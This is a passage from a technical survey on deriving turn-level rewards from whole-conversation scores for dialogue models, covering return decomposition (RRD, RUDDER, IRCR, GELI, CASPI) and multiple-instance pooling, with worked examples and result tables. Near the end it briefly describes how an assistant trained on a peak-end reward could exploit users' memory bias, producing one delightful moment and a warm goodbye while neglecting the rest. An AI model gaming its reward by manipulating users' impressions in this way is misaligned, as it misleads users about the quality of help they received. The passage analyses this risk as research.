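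Any neural reward model has *shared parameters*. The same network scores every turn, so it tends to give similar rewards to similar replies. Thousands of rewards that could otherwise vary independently are limited to patterns the network can easily express. This assumes that replies the network represents similarly have similar value. A network that takes only the latest turn as input can't represent most potentials, which removes much of the ambiguity, but it also can't reward an apology more when it follows a mistake than when it doesn't.

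The form of the model can even pick out a single solution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between replies without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues show that it has an implied reward for each token $a$,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the text before and after the token and $V$ is the future value under the best policy for the penalised objective. This is the original reward plus the change in a potential. Human raters supplied the comparisons, but the formula for the model, and nothing in the ratings, decided which of the equivalent rewards it would learn.

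Pretraining also affects which steps a language model judges to be good. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model judge each step of a solution and then the whole solution, and rewards it only for the final verdict. It argues that the step judgments also improve when a correct verdict depends on tracking which steps are valid. That condition is plausible for a mathematical proof, but much less so for a user's score of 6 for a conversation, which someone could predict quite well from the tone of the last message.

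*Smoothness* is a preference for rewards that change little between neighbouring turns. If the penalty is the sum of squared changes, it is 0 for rewards of (2, 2, 2) and 32 for (−2, 2, 6). This preference suits a conversation that slowly grows tedious, but it hides a single bad turn.

*Penalties* on large values behave similarly. Among all rewards for the booking that add up to 6, (2, 2, 2) has the smallest sum of squares, so without shared parameters a squared penalty brings back the uniform credit that decomposition was meant to replace. The loss in randomized return decomposition, which fits totals from random subsets of turns, also favours even rewards. In the regression, a small squared penalty gives (−½, −½). The correction then lowers the score by half a point, and the model predicts 6.5 for an uncorrected slip and 6 for a corrected one. A penalty on absolute values, which people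 often use to find the few turns that matter, can't separate (0, −1) from (−1, 0). Both penalties rule out (−3, +2), the only one of these answers that gives the correction a positive reward, although small rewards are a reasonable guess when nothing else is known.

*Side signals* add information that the score doesn't contain. Kang and colleagues train agents to coordinate everyday plans, such as who will present a pitch when only one of the two speakers knows whether she can attend. After each turn, the agent writes down the plan it would record if the conversation stopped there, and a program checks the plan against two versions of the scenario that require different answers. The results define a potential that is zero at the start and end of the conversation, so each conversation's total reward stays the same. Training raised the share of tasks on which the agent reached a correct and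 properly supported plan from 20.4% to 28.3%, compared with 26.3% for GRPO and 25.0% for PPO. The lead over GRPO is five of the 240 test tasks, which is too few to rule out chance. The method assumes that the provisional plan reflects the conversation's progress, and it needs a plan that a program can check.

In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) divide the final reward of a reasoning problem among parts of the model's reasoning, according to how much more probable each part makes a known answer and a known solution. They concede that the estimates could become nonsensical when several quite different solutions would work. Most conversations have many good continuations and no reference solution.

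*Some turn labels* can help a lot, because each one removes an unknown. If an annotator scores the slip at −3, the correction must be +2 to match the log. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on step labels and final outcomes together. Its model carries forward an estimate of whether the reasoning is still valid, and predicts at each step whether an error breaks it or a repair restores it. The loss on the final outcome therefore also trains the predictions for unlabelled steps. For conversations, the turn labels would have to measure each turn's contribution to the conversation score. A rating of 9 out of 10 for the quality of the apology doesn't measure how much the apology contributed to the conversation's score of 6.

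### Why a good policy can still be learnable

A policy needs the right ranking of whole conversations, and this is an easier target than the right reward for every turn. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show how much easier. They take $n$ scored episodes of $H$ steps from an old policy and fit step rewards $\hat r$ to the totals by least squares. For a new policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be the true average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

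$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy visits the pair to how often the old policy did. Methods that use a reward at every step depend on the same coefficient, so learning from totals needs no more data, up to powers of $H$.

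$C$ compares single steps. This is surprising because the log contains only totals for whole episodes, so comparing whole episodes would be the more obvious analysis. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely to make a certain choice at each of 20 steps, and the choices don't affect later states. Then $C$ is 2, while the same ratio for whole episodes is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

The explanation is that different routes into a state can combine with different endings. Suppose that once the assistant has the right city in a booking, the state "right city, not yet confirmed" captures everything relevant. The assistant can reach this state directly or by making a mistake and correcting it, and it can then confirm or fail to confirm. Let the fitted rewards have errors of $a_1$ on the direct route and $a_2$ on the detour, and errors of $b_1$ and $b_2$ on the two endings. If the log contains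 all four combinations and the fitted totals are right, then $a_i + b_j = 0$ for each combination. Both routes therefore have the same error ($a_1 = a_2$), and both endings cancel it ($b_1 = b_2 = -a_1$). The remaining error is the change in a potential, which is harmless.

Three combinations are enough to determine the fourth. If a clean booking with a confirmation scores 7, a clean one without a confirmation 6, and one with a corrected slip and a confirmation 6, then one with a corrected slip and no confirmation must score 6 + 6 − 7 = 5. The log still doesn't show how the lost point divides between the slip and its correction. That split matters only for a policy that leaves some slips uncorrected, and for such a policy $C$ is infinite because the log contains no reply that leaves a slip uncorrected.

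When a conversation's state is its full history, different histories never lead to the same state, so parts of different conversations can't be recombined. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that work token by token, because the last state contains the whole text and covering the states means covering entire episodes. Using a compact summary of the history as the state would restore the advantage, but then the score has to be a sum of rewards that depend only on the summary and the reply. Full histories always meet this requirement, since we can put the entire score on the last turn, but summaries may not, for instance when a user judges a second mistake more harshly because of the first and the summary doesn't record the first. The theorem is therefore strong evidence for tasks with a compact state, such as filling in the fields of a booking, and weak evidence for open-ended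 chat.

Jia and colleagues also show how developers can work around the missing rewards if they can continue a conversation from any point, for example with a simulated user. Developers can choose any fixed policy $\mu$ and reward each reply with its advantage, which is the expected final score if $\mu$ continues after that reply, minus the expected final score if $\mu$ writes the reply as well. The expected total reward for a policy $\pi$ is then $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy that maximizes this total also maximizes $J$. Rewarding each reply with only the first of the two expected scores can fail to select that policy.

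The results are less favourable when a learner has to gather its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals if some fixed set of data could cover all the policies under consideration. But they also construct a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on $d$ features, where the number of episodes needed is exponential in $d$ when learning from totals but only about $d^2$ when learning from rewards at each step. They also show that fitting a reward model first and choosing a policy afterwards can fail however many episodes the learner collects, because the policy settles where new data never expose the model's mistake. Their algorithm fits rewards and value estimates together, and favours combinations under which a high score is still possible, so that the learner tests them.

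## Fitting turn rewards that add up to the score

The most direct way to turn conversation scores into turn rewards is to train a network whose outputs add up to the score. Many sets of rewards can fit the same conversation scores, so the set the developer gets depends on the training method and the network's tendencies. Su, Vandyke and colleagues took this approach in 2015 with recurrent networks for spoken dialogue. Most current versions come from later work on video games and simulated robots, and researchers have since tried these methods on long human conversations.

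### The least-squares loss

The reward model reads the history and the reply of turn $t$ and outputs a turn reward $\hat r_t$. Training minimises the squared gap between the score $S$ and the sum of these outputs, averaged over the logged conversations:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(S - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r_t\Big)^2\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this return decomposition, because an episode's total reward is called its return. The regression of Efroni and colleagues is the special case in which each state-action pair has a separate reward. A neural network can also score replies that are not in the log.

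Suppose an untrained network gives each turn of the booking 2.5 points. The total is 7.5, which is 1.5 above the score of 6. The derivative of the squared gap with respect to each turn reward is $-2(6 - 7.5) = 3$, so the update pushes all three rewards down equally. The network therefore has to learn from other conversations to reward the slip and the confirmation differently. Confirmations also occur in bookings that scored 7 or 8, which push their rewards back up, while wrong cities occur mostly in bookings with lower scores.

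The loss assumes that a conversation's score is the sum of its turn rewards. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives examples where this is natural, such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory makes. It is less clear that a user's rating works this way. Pleasant chats of ten and a hundred turns may both get an 8, which makes the average turn reward 0.8 in the first and 0.08 in the second, and the network's input at turn 5 doesn't show how long the conversation will be. Subtracting the average score from every label before training helps, because an ordinary turn can then have a reward of zero in a conversation of any length.

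Another difficulty is that each update takes a lot of compute. The loss has one label per conversation, so the network must score every turn, each with its full history. This is a problem both for a simulated robot that takes 1,000 steps and for a language model reading a half-hour conversation.

### Predicting the total from a sample of turns

Randomized return decomposition (RRD), the method of Ren and colleagues, scores only $K$ of the $T$ turns in each update. It draws a random set $I$ of $K$ turns, adds up their predicted rewards and scales the result up to the whole conversation:

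$$\hat S_I = \frac{T}{K} \sum_{t \in I} \hat r_t.$$

Every turn is equally likely to be in the sample, so the average of $\hat S_I$ over all samples is the full total, $\hat S = \sum_t \hat r_t$. RRD then minimises the average of $(S - \hat S_I)^2$. This differs from the original loss, as we can see by adding and subtracting the full total:

$$(S - \hat S_I)^2 = (S - \hat S)^2 + 2(S - \hat S)(\hat S - \hat S_I) + (\hat S - \hat S_I)^2.$$

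When we average over samples, the middle term vanishes, because $\hat S_I$ equals $\hat S$ on average. The last term becomes the variance of $\hat S_I$, for which there is a standard formula when the sample contains no turn twice. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\big[(S - \hat S_I)^2\big] = (S - \hat S)^2 + T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the turn rewards within the conversation. The added term is a penalty on uneven rewards. It is largest at $K = 1$ and disappears at $K = T$.

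For the booking, three sets of rewards that all add up to 6 have very different penalties:

| Turn rewards | Penalty, K = 1 | Penalty, K = 2 | Penalty, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 6) | 72 | 18 | 0 |
| (−2, 2, 6) | 96 | 24 | 0 |

A shortcut to save computation thus also influences which of the sum-equal rewards the network learns, and it favours the flat ones.

Ren and colleagues regard the penalty as an advantage, and their experiments support this view. They trained simulated robots to move in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, revealing only the total reward at the end of each episode. With samples of $K = 64$ steps and 30 runs per task, RRD generally learned faster than earlier methods and ended with better policies. A version that subtracts an estimate of the variance, which restores the original loss, did worse on most tasks. Larger samples generally worked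 better than very small ones, but samples above 64 steps brought clear gains on only one task.

A preference for flat rewards suits running robots, because one good stride earns about as much as the next. Conversations are often less even.

### Giving every turn the whole score

At $K = 1$, the network has to predict the total from each turn alone. Ren and colleagues prove that, if all episodes have the same length and the network is flexible enough, the best reward for a turn is the average of $S/T$ over the episodes that contain it.

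This is almost the same as an earlier method, iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR), which Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) introduced in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*. IRCR rewards an action in a given state with the average score of all past episodes that include it, after rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1. It needs no reward network. Gangwani and colleagues demonstrated it in a 50-by-50 grid world, where the agent learned only at the end of an episode how far it was from the goal. The rewards became sensible along the diagonal from the start to the goal but stayed imprecise in the far corners, which did little harm because the agent had no need to go there.

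The averaging requires the same state and action to recur, and full conversation histories hardly ever do. When they don't, each turn receives the score of its own conversation, which is the uniform credit that decomposition is supposed to improve on. Any averaging across similar turns has to come from the network that learns from these rewards. Gangwani and colleagues rely on the network in this way for their simulated robots, where exact states don't recur either.

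The factor $1/T$ matters when conversations differ in length. Without it, the booking with the slip gets 6 points for each of its three turns, a total of 18, while a clean booking gets 7 for each of its two turns, a total of 14. Whole-conversation training on these rewards would teach the assistant to make the slip. Dividing by the number of turns brings the totals back to 6 and 7. One-turn training avoids the problem because it compares the 7 for the right city directly with the 6 for the wrong one, without adding up the turns.

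### Rewarding changes in the predicted score

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict the final score after every step, and rewards each step with the change in that prediction. Suppose such a network predicts 5 before the booking starts, 3 after the wrong city, 5 after the correction and 6 after the confirmation. The turn rewards are then −2, +2 and +1.

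These rewards add up to 1, the last prediction (6) minus the starting 5, which no reply can change. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) instead starts counting from zero, so the first turn gets 3 rather than −2 and the total is 6. If the user then gives a 7, RUDDER adds the missing point as an extra reward at the end. The total therefore always matches the true score, which keeps the best policies the same even if the predictions are poor, though good predictions make learning faster.

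These rewards are changes in forecast, but they differ from the −1.3, +0.2 and +0.5 that the same booking received when the forecast accounted for this assistant usually correcting its slips. A network that predicts 3 after the slip and 5 after the correction was probably trained on conversations in which assistants often left slips uncorrected. The reward for a correction therefore depends on which assistants' conversations are in the log, and it becomes outdated as the policy improves. To address this, RUDDER keeps training the network on new episodes while the policy learns.

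If the predictions are accurate for the current policy, they already account for everything foreseeable, so later changes in them average out to zero after any reply. The expected delayed reward is therefore zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution with this property optimal. It reduces the problem to comparing immediate rewards, as in one-turn training.

Accurate predictions are hard to get early in a conversation. A network trained only on its final prediction can ignore the slip and rely on the user's last message, because "perfect, thanks" is good evidence of a decent score. Its prediction then changes only at the last turn, which gets all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away. Later states contain traces of the actions that led to them, so the network can predict the score without using the actions themselves. To counter this, they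 feed the network the differences between successive states. Selvakumar's version also adds a second loss that penalises prediction errors at every step, at half the weight of the loss on the final prediction. Neither measure removes the problem completely in conversation, where a user can write "thanks for fixing the city" many turns later.

Taking differences also amplifies noise. If each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the error in a turn's reward has a standard deviation of 0.71, which is large compared with the +1 for the confirmation. If the errors of successive predictions have a correlation of 0.9, they mostly cancel, and the standard deviation falls to 0.22. This is one reason RUDDER uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose memory can stay unchanged until something informative happens. Successive predictions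 use the same memory, so they tend to share errors. A network that evaluates each state separately has no such memory, so it may assign rewards to steps that changed nothing.

RUDDER brought large gains on artificial tasks and modest ones on Atari games. On three artificial tasks, its advantage over standard methods appeared to grow exponentially with the delay of the reward. Across 52 Atari games, adding it to PPO led to faster learning on 32 and higher final scores on 29. The clearest gains came on games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the reward arrives well after the throw that earned it.

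A newer comparison between RUDDER and Selvakumar's method uses a task modelled on RUDDER's introductory example, in which an agent decides whether a watch is worth repairing and learns 50 steps later whether the decision turned out well. Over 20 runs, RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the task, while Selvakumar's method needed 1,532. Selvakumar's method uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control, and gives credit only to the decisions that changed those parts. The test needs a short list of state variables, which a conversation doesn't have. For a language model that operates apps, Selvakumar replaces the test with a rule that picks out tool calls that change something, and the evidence for this version is one training run per method.

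### Learning from which dialogue scored better

Turn rewards can also come from comparisons between dialogues. *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue*, or CASPI (Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong, 2022), does this with MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 written dialogues in which one person plays a tourist and another a clerk at an information centre.

Comparisons require dialogues of varying quality, but almost all the human clerks were competent. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore trained ten small dialogue models on different parts of the data. After every pass through the data, each model wrote replies for dialogues it had not seen. The replies improve during training, so they range from clumsy to nearly human. A program then gives each dialogue a score $M$ based on whether it offers the right hotel or train, whether it supplies the information the tourist asked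 for, and how closely its wording resembles the human clerk's.

For a pair of dialogues, the reward network gives each turn a number between 0 and 1 and adds these up into totals $R_1$ and $R_2$. The predicted probability that the first dialogue is better is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\phi(R_1)}{\phi(R_1) + \phi(R_2)},$$

where $\phi$ is either the exponential function or simply the total itself, which worked better. Training moves this probability towards $M_1/(M_1 + M_2)$, so the network learns by how much one dialogue beat the other as well as which one won.

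The clean booking has a score of 7 and the one with the slip has a score of 6, so the target is 7/13, or 0.54. If $\phi$ is the total itself, only the ratio of the totals matters, so totals of 1.4 and 1.2 meet this target, and so do 0.7 and 0.6. If $\phi$ is the exponential function, only the difference between the totals matters, and it has to be 0.15. Comparisons therefore leave either the scale of the totals or their level undetermined, but this doesn't affect which conversation ranks higher. They also don't determine how to divide a total among its turns, because the formula contains only totals. The lower limit of 0 adds a restriction that the least-squares loss doesn't have, since the turn with the wrong city can get a reward of 0 but can't lower the total.

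CASPI uses the learned rewards as weights, so a dialogue model that imitates the human clerks learns more from turns with high rewards. This raised the combined test score of one strong dialogue model from 97.8 to 108.1 (median of five runs). The gain is large, but the test score consists of nearly the same measures used to train the reward network, and no user rated the training dialogues. Ramachandran and colleagues tried two ways of scoring success. They preferred to count the fraction of requests that the clerk met, because with an all-or-nothing score the value of one turn depends on whether later turns supply the rest of the information. The all-or-nothing version reached 106.8, which suggests that the choice matters little here.

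### A test on half-hour conversations

*Global Reward to Local Rewards* (2024), the final version of a paper by Lee and colleagues, is the main test of return decomposition on human conversations and human ratings. Its method, GELI (global explicit and local implicit feedback), uses the half-hour video conversations in CANDOR and the survey rating of how the participant had felt overall. The ratings run from 0 to 100, and about three quarters are above 70. The reward model is BART, a 406-million-parameter language model, with a few extra layers. Lee and colleagues trained it on 500 conversations and tested it on 50.

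To the loss on the totals, GELI adds a local signal from the listener's face. An image classifier judges the listener's expression in response to each turn, and $f_t$ is 1 if the expression is positive and 0 otherwise. With $L_{\text{sum}}$ for the RRD loss, the full loss is

$$L_{\text{GELI}} = \lambda\, L_{\text{sum}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_t - \hat r_t)^2\big].$$

On its own, the second part would make the reward equal the probability that the listener reacts with a positive expression. The video is used only to produce training labels. The reward model takes text as input, so it can later score a chatbot's replies without a camera.

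Lee and colleagues report two measures for each reward model. The first is the squared error between the predicted total and the rating. The second, the affect gap, is the average reward of turns that met with a positive expression minus the average reward of the other turns.

| Reward model | Squared error of the total | Affect gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the mean rating | 245 | 0 |
| IRCR | 394 | 0.008 |
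| RUDDER | 286 | 0.003 |
| RRD, K = 32 | 172 | 0.007 |
| RRD, K = 160 | 188 | 0.008 |
| Facial affect alone | 1,546 | 0.256 |
| IRCR with affect | 723 | 0.392 |
| RUDDER with affect | 624 | 0.030 |
| RRD with affect (GELI) | 177 | 0.063 |
| Human raters | – | 0.087 |

RRD is the only decomposition that predicted the ratings better than always guessing the mean. Its typical error is 13.1 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 15.7 for the mean. RUDDER's rewards add up to its last prediction, so its mean squared error of 286 (a typical error of 16.9 points) presumably means that the network predicted ratings worse than the mean did, even after reading the whole conversation. Overfitting is a likely cause, since there were only 500 training conversations. The comparison is less fair to IRCR, which is designed to get the relative sizes of rewards right, not to match totals.

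Lee and colleagues trained each reward model only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs. The test set is also small, at 50 conversations. If the errors are roughly normal, the mean squared error has a standard error of about a fifth of its value. The difference between 172 and 177 is therefore meaningless, and even the order of RRD and the mean rating could be less certain than it looks.

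### Flat rewards

The rewards that fit the totals best hardly differ from turn to turn. RRD's predicted rewards had a variance of 0.023, or a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Lee and colleagues describe this model as very conservative and say its predictions often converge to the mean. The affect gap of 0.007 fits that description, since a turn that made the listener smile received almost the same reward as one that didn't.

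Rewards this flat can still predict totals. In a conversation of 100 turns, raising every reward by 0.16 lifts the total from 78, roughly the average rating, to 94. A network can detect a warm conversation from its general tone and score all of its turns slightly higher, without identifying which turns made it warm. It seems most plausible that RRD does this, which would make it a reasonable predictor of conversation scores but a poor guide to individual replies.

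The variance penalty explains only part of the flatness. For 100 turns and $K = 32$, the penalty is about 215 times the variance, so a variance of 0.023 adds about 5 points of squared error. This discourages differences between turns but doesn't prevent them. The version with $K = 160$ is a rough check, because CANDOR conversations average about 160 speaking turns, so the penalty is small or absent for a typical conversation. That version's affect gap was still only 0.008. The larger problem is probably that there are only 500 ratings from which to learn rewards for about 30,000 replies.

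Adding the facial signal to RRD more than tripled the variance, to 0.078, and made the affect gap nine times as large, while the fit to the totals stayed about the same. Two reward models can therefore give similar conversation scores but considerably different turn rewards, as we would expect from the potentials in the proof. The combination worked only with RRD, since adding the same signal to IRCR or RUDDER roughly doubled their squared errors.

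It is harder to tell whether the new differences between turns are faithful. The second loss trains the affect gap directly, so the gap's growth shows little more than that the model learned the signal. For the human figure, annotators read the history and the next utterance and judged whether that utterance would leave the listener with a positive feeling. Their judgments averaged 0.087 (± 0.05) higher for utterances that had in fact met a positive expression, so people could barely predict expressions from text either. GELI's 0.063 is close to that number, but a reward and an annotator's yes or no are on different scales, and the model that learned from affect alone exceeded the human value by a factor of three. People also smile out of politeness, and may look serious while someone is helping them. The stronger arguments for the facial signal are that it came from the moment of the turn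 and that human judges preferred the policy trained with it to the one trained on RRD alone.

### What later methods kept

Later methods use RUDDER's rule of rewarding changes in a prediction without its recurrent network. Ielanskyi and colleagues, including Sepp Hochreiter, who also worked on RUDDER, use the language model that wrote the reasoning as the predictor, so they don't need to train a second model. *A²TGPO* (2026), a training method for agents that use tools, rewards each turn with the change in the probability that the policy assigns to the correct answer, which takes one extra pass through the model per turn. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) replaces the prediction with a measurement. One model searches for evidence and another writes the answer. After every search, the second model answers from the evidence gathered so far,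 and the reward for the search is the change in the answer's evaluation. *TRACE* (2026), which gives turn-level rewards to agents on long tasks, also names RUDDER and potential-based rewards as forerunners.

Zhang describes ITPO, which works without a separate reward model by deriving turn rewards from changes in the policy's own log-probabilities. It builds on the implied rewards that Rafailov and colleagues found in DPO. Work on return decomposition has also continued in games and robotics, where it began. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) assigns rewards to stretches of an episode and uses the differences between them as the rewards for single steps.

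Many newer methods for language models need either a correct answer or an evaluation that a program can repeat after every turn. A user's rating of a half-hour conversation provides neither. GELI's successor, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, therefore uses a language model to divide each score among the turns, instead of fitting a sum to the ratings as GELI did.

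## Multiple-instance learning: which turns decide the score

A user rating the booking conversation might add up its turns, as fitting a sum assumes, but might also average them, go by the worst one or mostly remember how the conversation ended. Each of these rules attributes the same score to different turns. Multiple-instance learning, the study of how to label single items when only groups carry labels, makes the choice of rule explicit.

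### Bags and instances

Researchers in this field call a group a *bag* and its members *instances*. In sound recognition, a bag might be a ten-second recording labelled "contains a train horn", and its instances would be the short frames within it. A conversation can also be a bag, with its score as the label and its turns as the instances. *Using Customer Service Dialogues for Satisfaction Analysis with Context-Assisted Multiple Instance Learning* (Song, Bing and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to chats on the shopping platform Taobao. The labels came from customers' star ratings, and the instances were the customers' messages.

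Under the *standard assumption*, a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is:

$$y(B) = \max\{y(x_1), \dots, y(x_T)\}.$$

"Positive" only means that the instance contains what the researcher is looking for. If the researcher is looking for bad turns, a positive instance is a failed turn, and a positive bag is a conversation that left the user dissatisfied.

A typical model estimates the probability $p_t$ that turn $t$ failed. A *pooling function* then combines these estimates into $P$, the predicted probability that the user was dissatisfied. With $y = 1$ for a dissatisfied user and $y = 0$ for a satisfied one, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

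$$L = -y \log P - (1-y)\log(1-P), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_t}.$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial P$ is the same for every turn. The pooling function determines the other factor, and therefore which turns' estimates change after a wrong prediction.

### Pooling functions as theories of judgment

Suppose a half-trained model gives the three turns of the booking failure probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2.

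| Pooling function | $P$ | Value for the booking | $\partial P/\partial p_t$ for turns 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.37 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Sum | $\sum_t p_t$ | 1.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Maximum | $\max_t p_t$ | 0.8 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Minimum | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Noisy-or | $1 - \prod_t (1-p_t)$ | 0.86 | 0.72, 0.16, 0.18 |
| Softmax-weighted sum, $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\sum_t w_t p_t$ | 0.75 | 1.14, −0.06, −0.08 |

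In the last row, the weights are $w_t = e^{p_t/\alpha} / \sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}$. A lower temperature $\alpha$ puts more weight on the turns most likely to have failed.

The *mean* suits a language lesson of thirty exchanges, where one weak answer hardly matters, but not a conversation in which 29 turns go well and one deletes the user's files. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) provides some evidence for the mean. It predicted whether users found a conversation satisfactory, and accuracy rose from 68% to 79% when the model also received the average of the estimated turn ratings, which was its most important input. But the paper compared the model with and without the average, so the rating of the worst turn might have helped as much. Song and colleagues call averaging crude and use learned attention weights instead. In their example, a customer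 argues about who should pay for a return, and the dissatisfaction is mostly in the last few messages.

Unlike the mean, the *sum* grows with the length of the conversation. It suits an errand in which every clumsy turn takes another minute of the user's time, but not a long, friendly chat, where a hundred tiny flaws would add up to a higher total than a single disaster. The sum for the booking, 1.1, is an expected number of failures, so it needs a loss for numbers instead of probabilities.

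With the *maximum*, one failure is enough to give the whole conversation a bad score. This rule fits an assistant that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, however helpful its other replies were. It does not fit the booking, where the wrong city lowered the score by only one point out of seven. Only the turn with the highest estimate receives a gradient, so if a conversation contains two failures, the model may learn from only one of them.

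With the *minimum*, one good turn is enough for the whole conversation to count as good. This works for a printer-repair session in which four suggestions fail and the fifth succeeds, but not for a conversation that opens with a pleasant greeting and then never helps the user, because the greeting would count as the good turn.

*Noisy-or* treats every turn as a separate chance of ruining the conversation. That is reasonable for a list of unrelated questions, but it counts a single misunderstanding that lasts five turns five times. It has a worse problem in long conversations. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained speech recognisers that knew which sounds occurred in an utterance but not when. The noisy-or model gave one sound a probability of about 0.02 in every frame of a 130-frame utterance. Noisy-or combines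 these into $1 - 0.98^{130}$, or 0.93, so the model predicted the label correctly without locating the sound, which left little error to learn from. The error rate was 91.5% with noisy-or and 40.7% with the maximum. A 130-turn conversation could get a confident prediction of dissatisfaction in the same way, even if every turn had a low probability of causing it.

The *softmax-weighted sum* approaches the maximum at low temperatures and the mean at high ones. It suits a support call in which one rude reply dominates the user's impression but two are worse than one. In the table, its gradient in a bad conversation raises the estimate for the wrong city and slightly lowers the other two. But it gives the same prediction if the wrong city comes last and stays uncorrected, which any user would find worse. All six rules ignore the order of the turns because, as *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance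 Learning* (2018) explains, the usual formulation requires this of a pooling function. A model can still take order into account if its estimate for a turn depends on the turns before it.

The choice of rule can matter much more for single instances than for whole bags. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained the same network with different rules to recognise 17 vehicle and warning sounds. The labels for about 50,000 training recordings listed only which sounds occurred, while the test labels also gave their times. F1 combines the share of sounds a model finds with the share of its detections that are right.

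| Pooling function | F1 for whole recordings | Share of sound segments found | Share of detected segments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3 | 27.7% | 49.0% |
| Mean | 50.0 | 48.5% | 36.0% |
| Weighted mean, with $p_t$ as its own weight | 49.5 | 42.0% | 45.6% |

Averaging the frame estimates was best for labelling whole recordings but produced the most false detections, because a positive label raises the estimate for every frame. Taking the maximum missed nearly three quarters of the segments that contained a sound. These results suggest that averaging turn rewards would penalise good turns in bad conversations, while taking the maximum would miss many bad turns. Averaging would still score best in a test that used only conversation scores.

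### The peak and the end

According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. In its simplest form, the rule averages the two. A judge gave the booking's turns quality ratings of 2, 9 and 9. If the slip is the most intense moment, the peak-end score is (2 + 9)/2, or 5.5, while the mean is 6.7. Ten more ordinary turns in the middle would not change the peak-end score. Half of the gradient goes to the most intense turn and half to the last, so the apology gets no credit.

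Early, Bewley and colleagues take the rule from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). They conclude that it is unrealistic to assume people add up their moment-to-moment impressions. They also point to evidence that people's judgments include what they expect to happen next. The evidence from conversations is weaker. A memory bias need not explain the larger weights for later turns in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. It need not explain the late dissatisfaction in the Taobao example either, since customers learn at the end of a service chat whether their problem is solved.

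If the ending gets extra weight because of a memory bias, the developer has to decide whether to train on it. An assistant rewarded by the peak-end rule would learn to produce one delightful moment and a warm goodbye, and could neglect the rest of the conversation. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should exploit such a bias, but argue that the reward model must include it either way. Otherwise, the model's estimate of a response's quality would include the effect of its position in the conversation.

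### Rewards that depend on memory

Early and colleagues keep the sum but let each reward depend on a hidden state $m_t$, a running summary of what has happened so far. With $x_t$ for turn $t$,

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \delta(m_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where the model has to learn both the reward function $r$ and the update rule $\delta$. Every turn receives a gradient through its own reward and another through its effect on the memory behind later rewards. This *recurrent sum* can represent a user who forgives a first mistake but not a second. In fact, with enough memory it can fit any score that depends on the transcript. Only something outside the transcript can contradict it, such as a kitchen fire that the user never mentions.

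To find out whether such a model recovers the right rewards, Early and colleagues needed tasks with known rewards. They built four in which an agent moves around a square and can enter a treasure zone:

- In *Timer*, the treasure costs a point per step for the first 50 steps and pays a point per step afterwards.
- In *Moving*, the treasure slides from side to side.
- In *Key*, it pays only if the agent has already visited another zone to collect a key.
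- In *Charger*, it pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.

In the fifth task, a modified version of the game Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. The models' only training labels were the total rewards of each trajectory, which a program had calculated.

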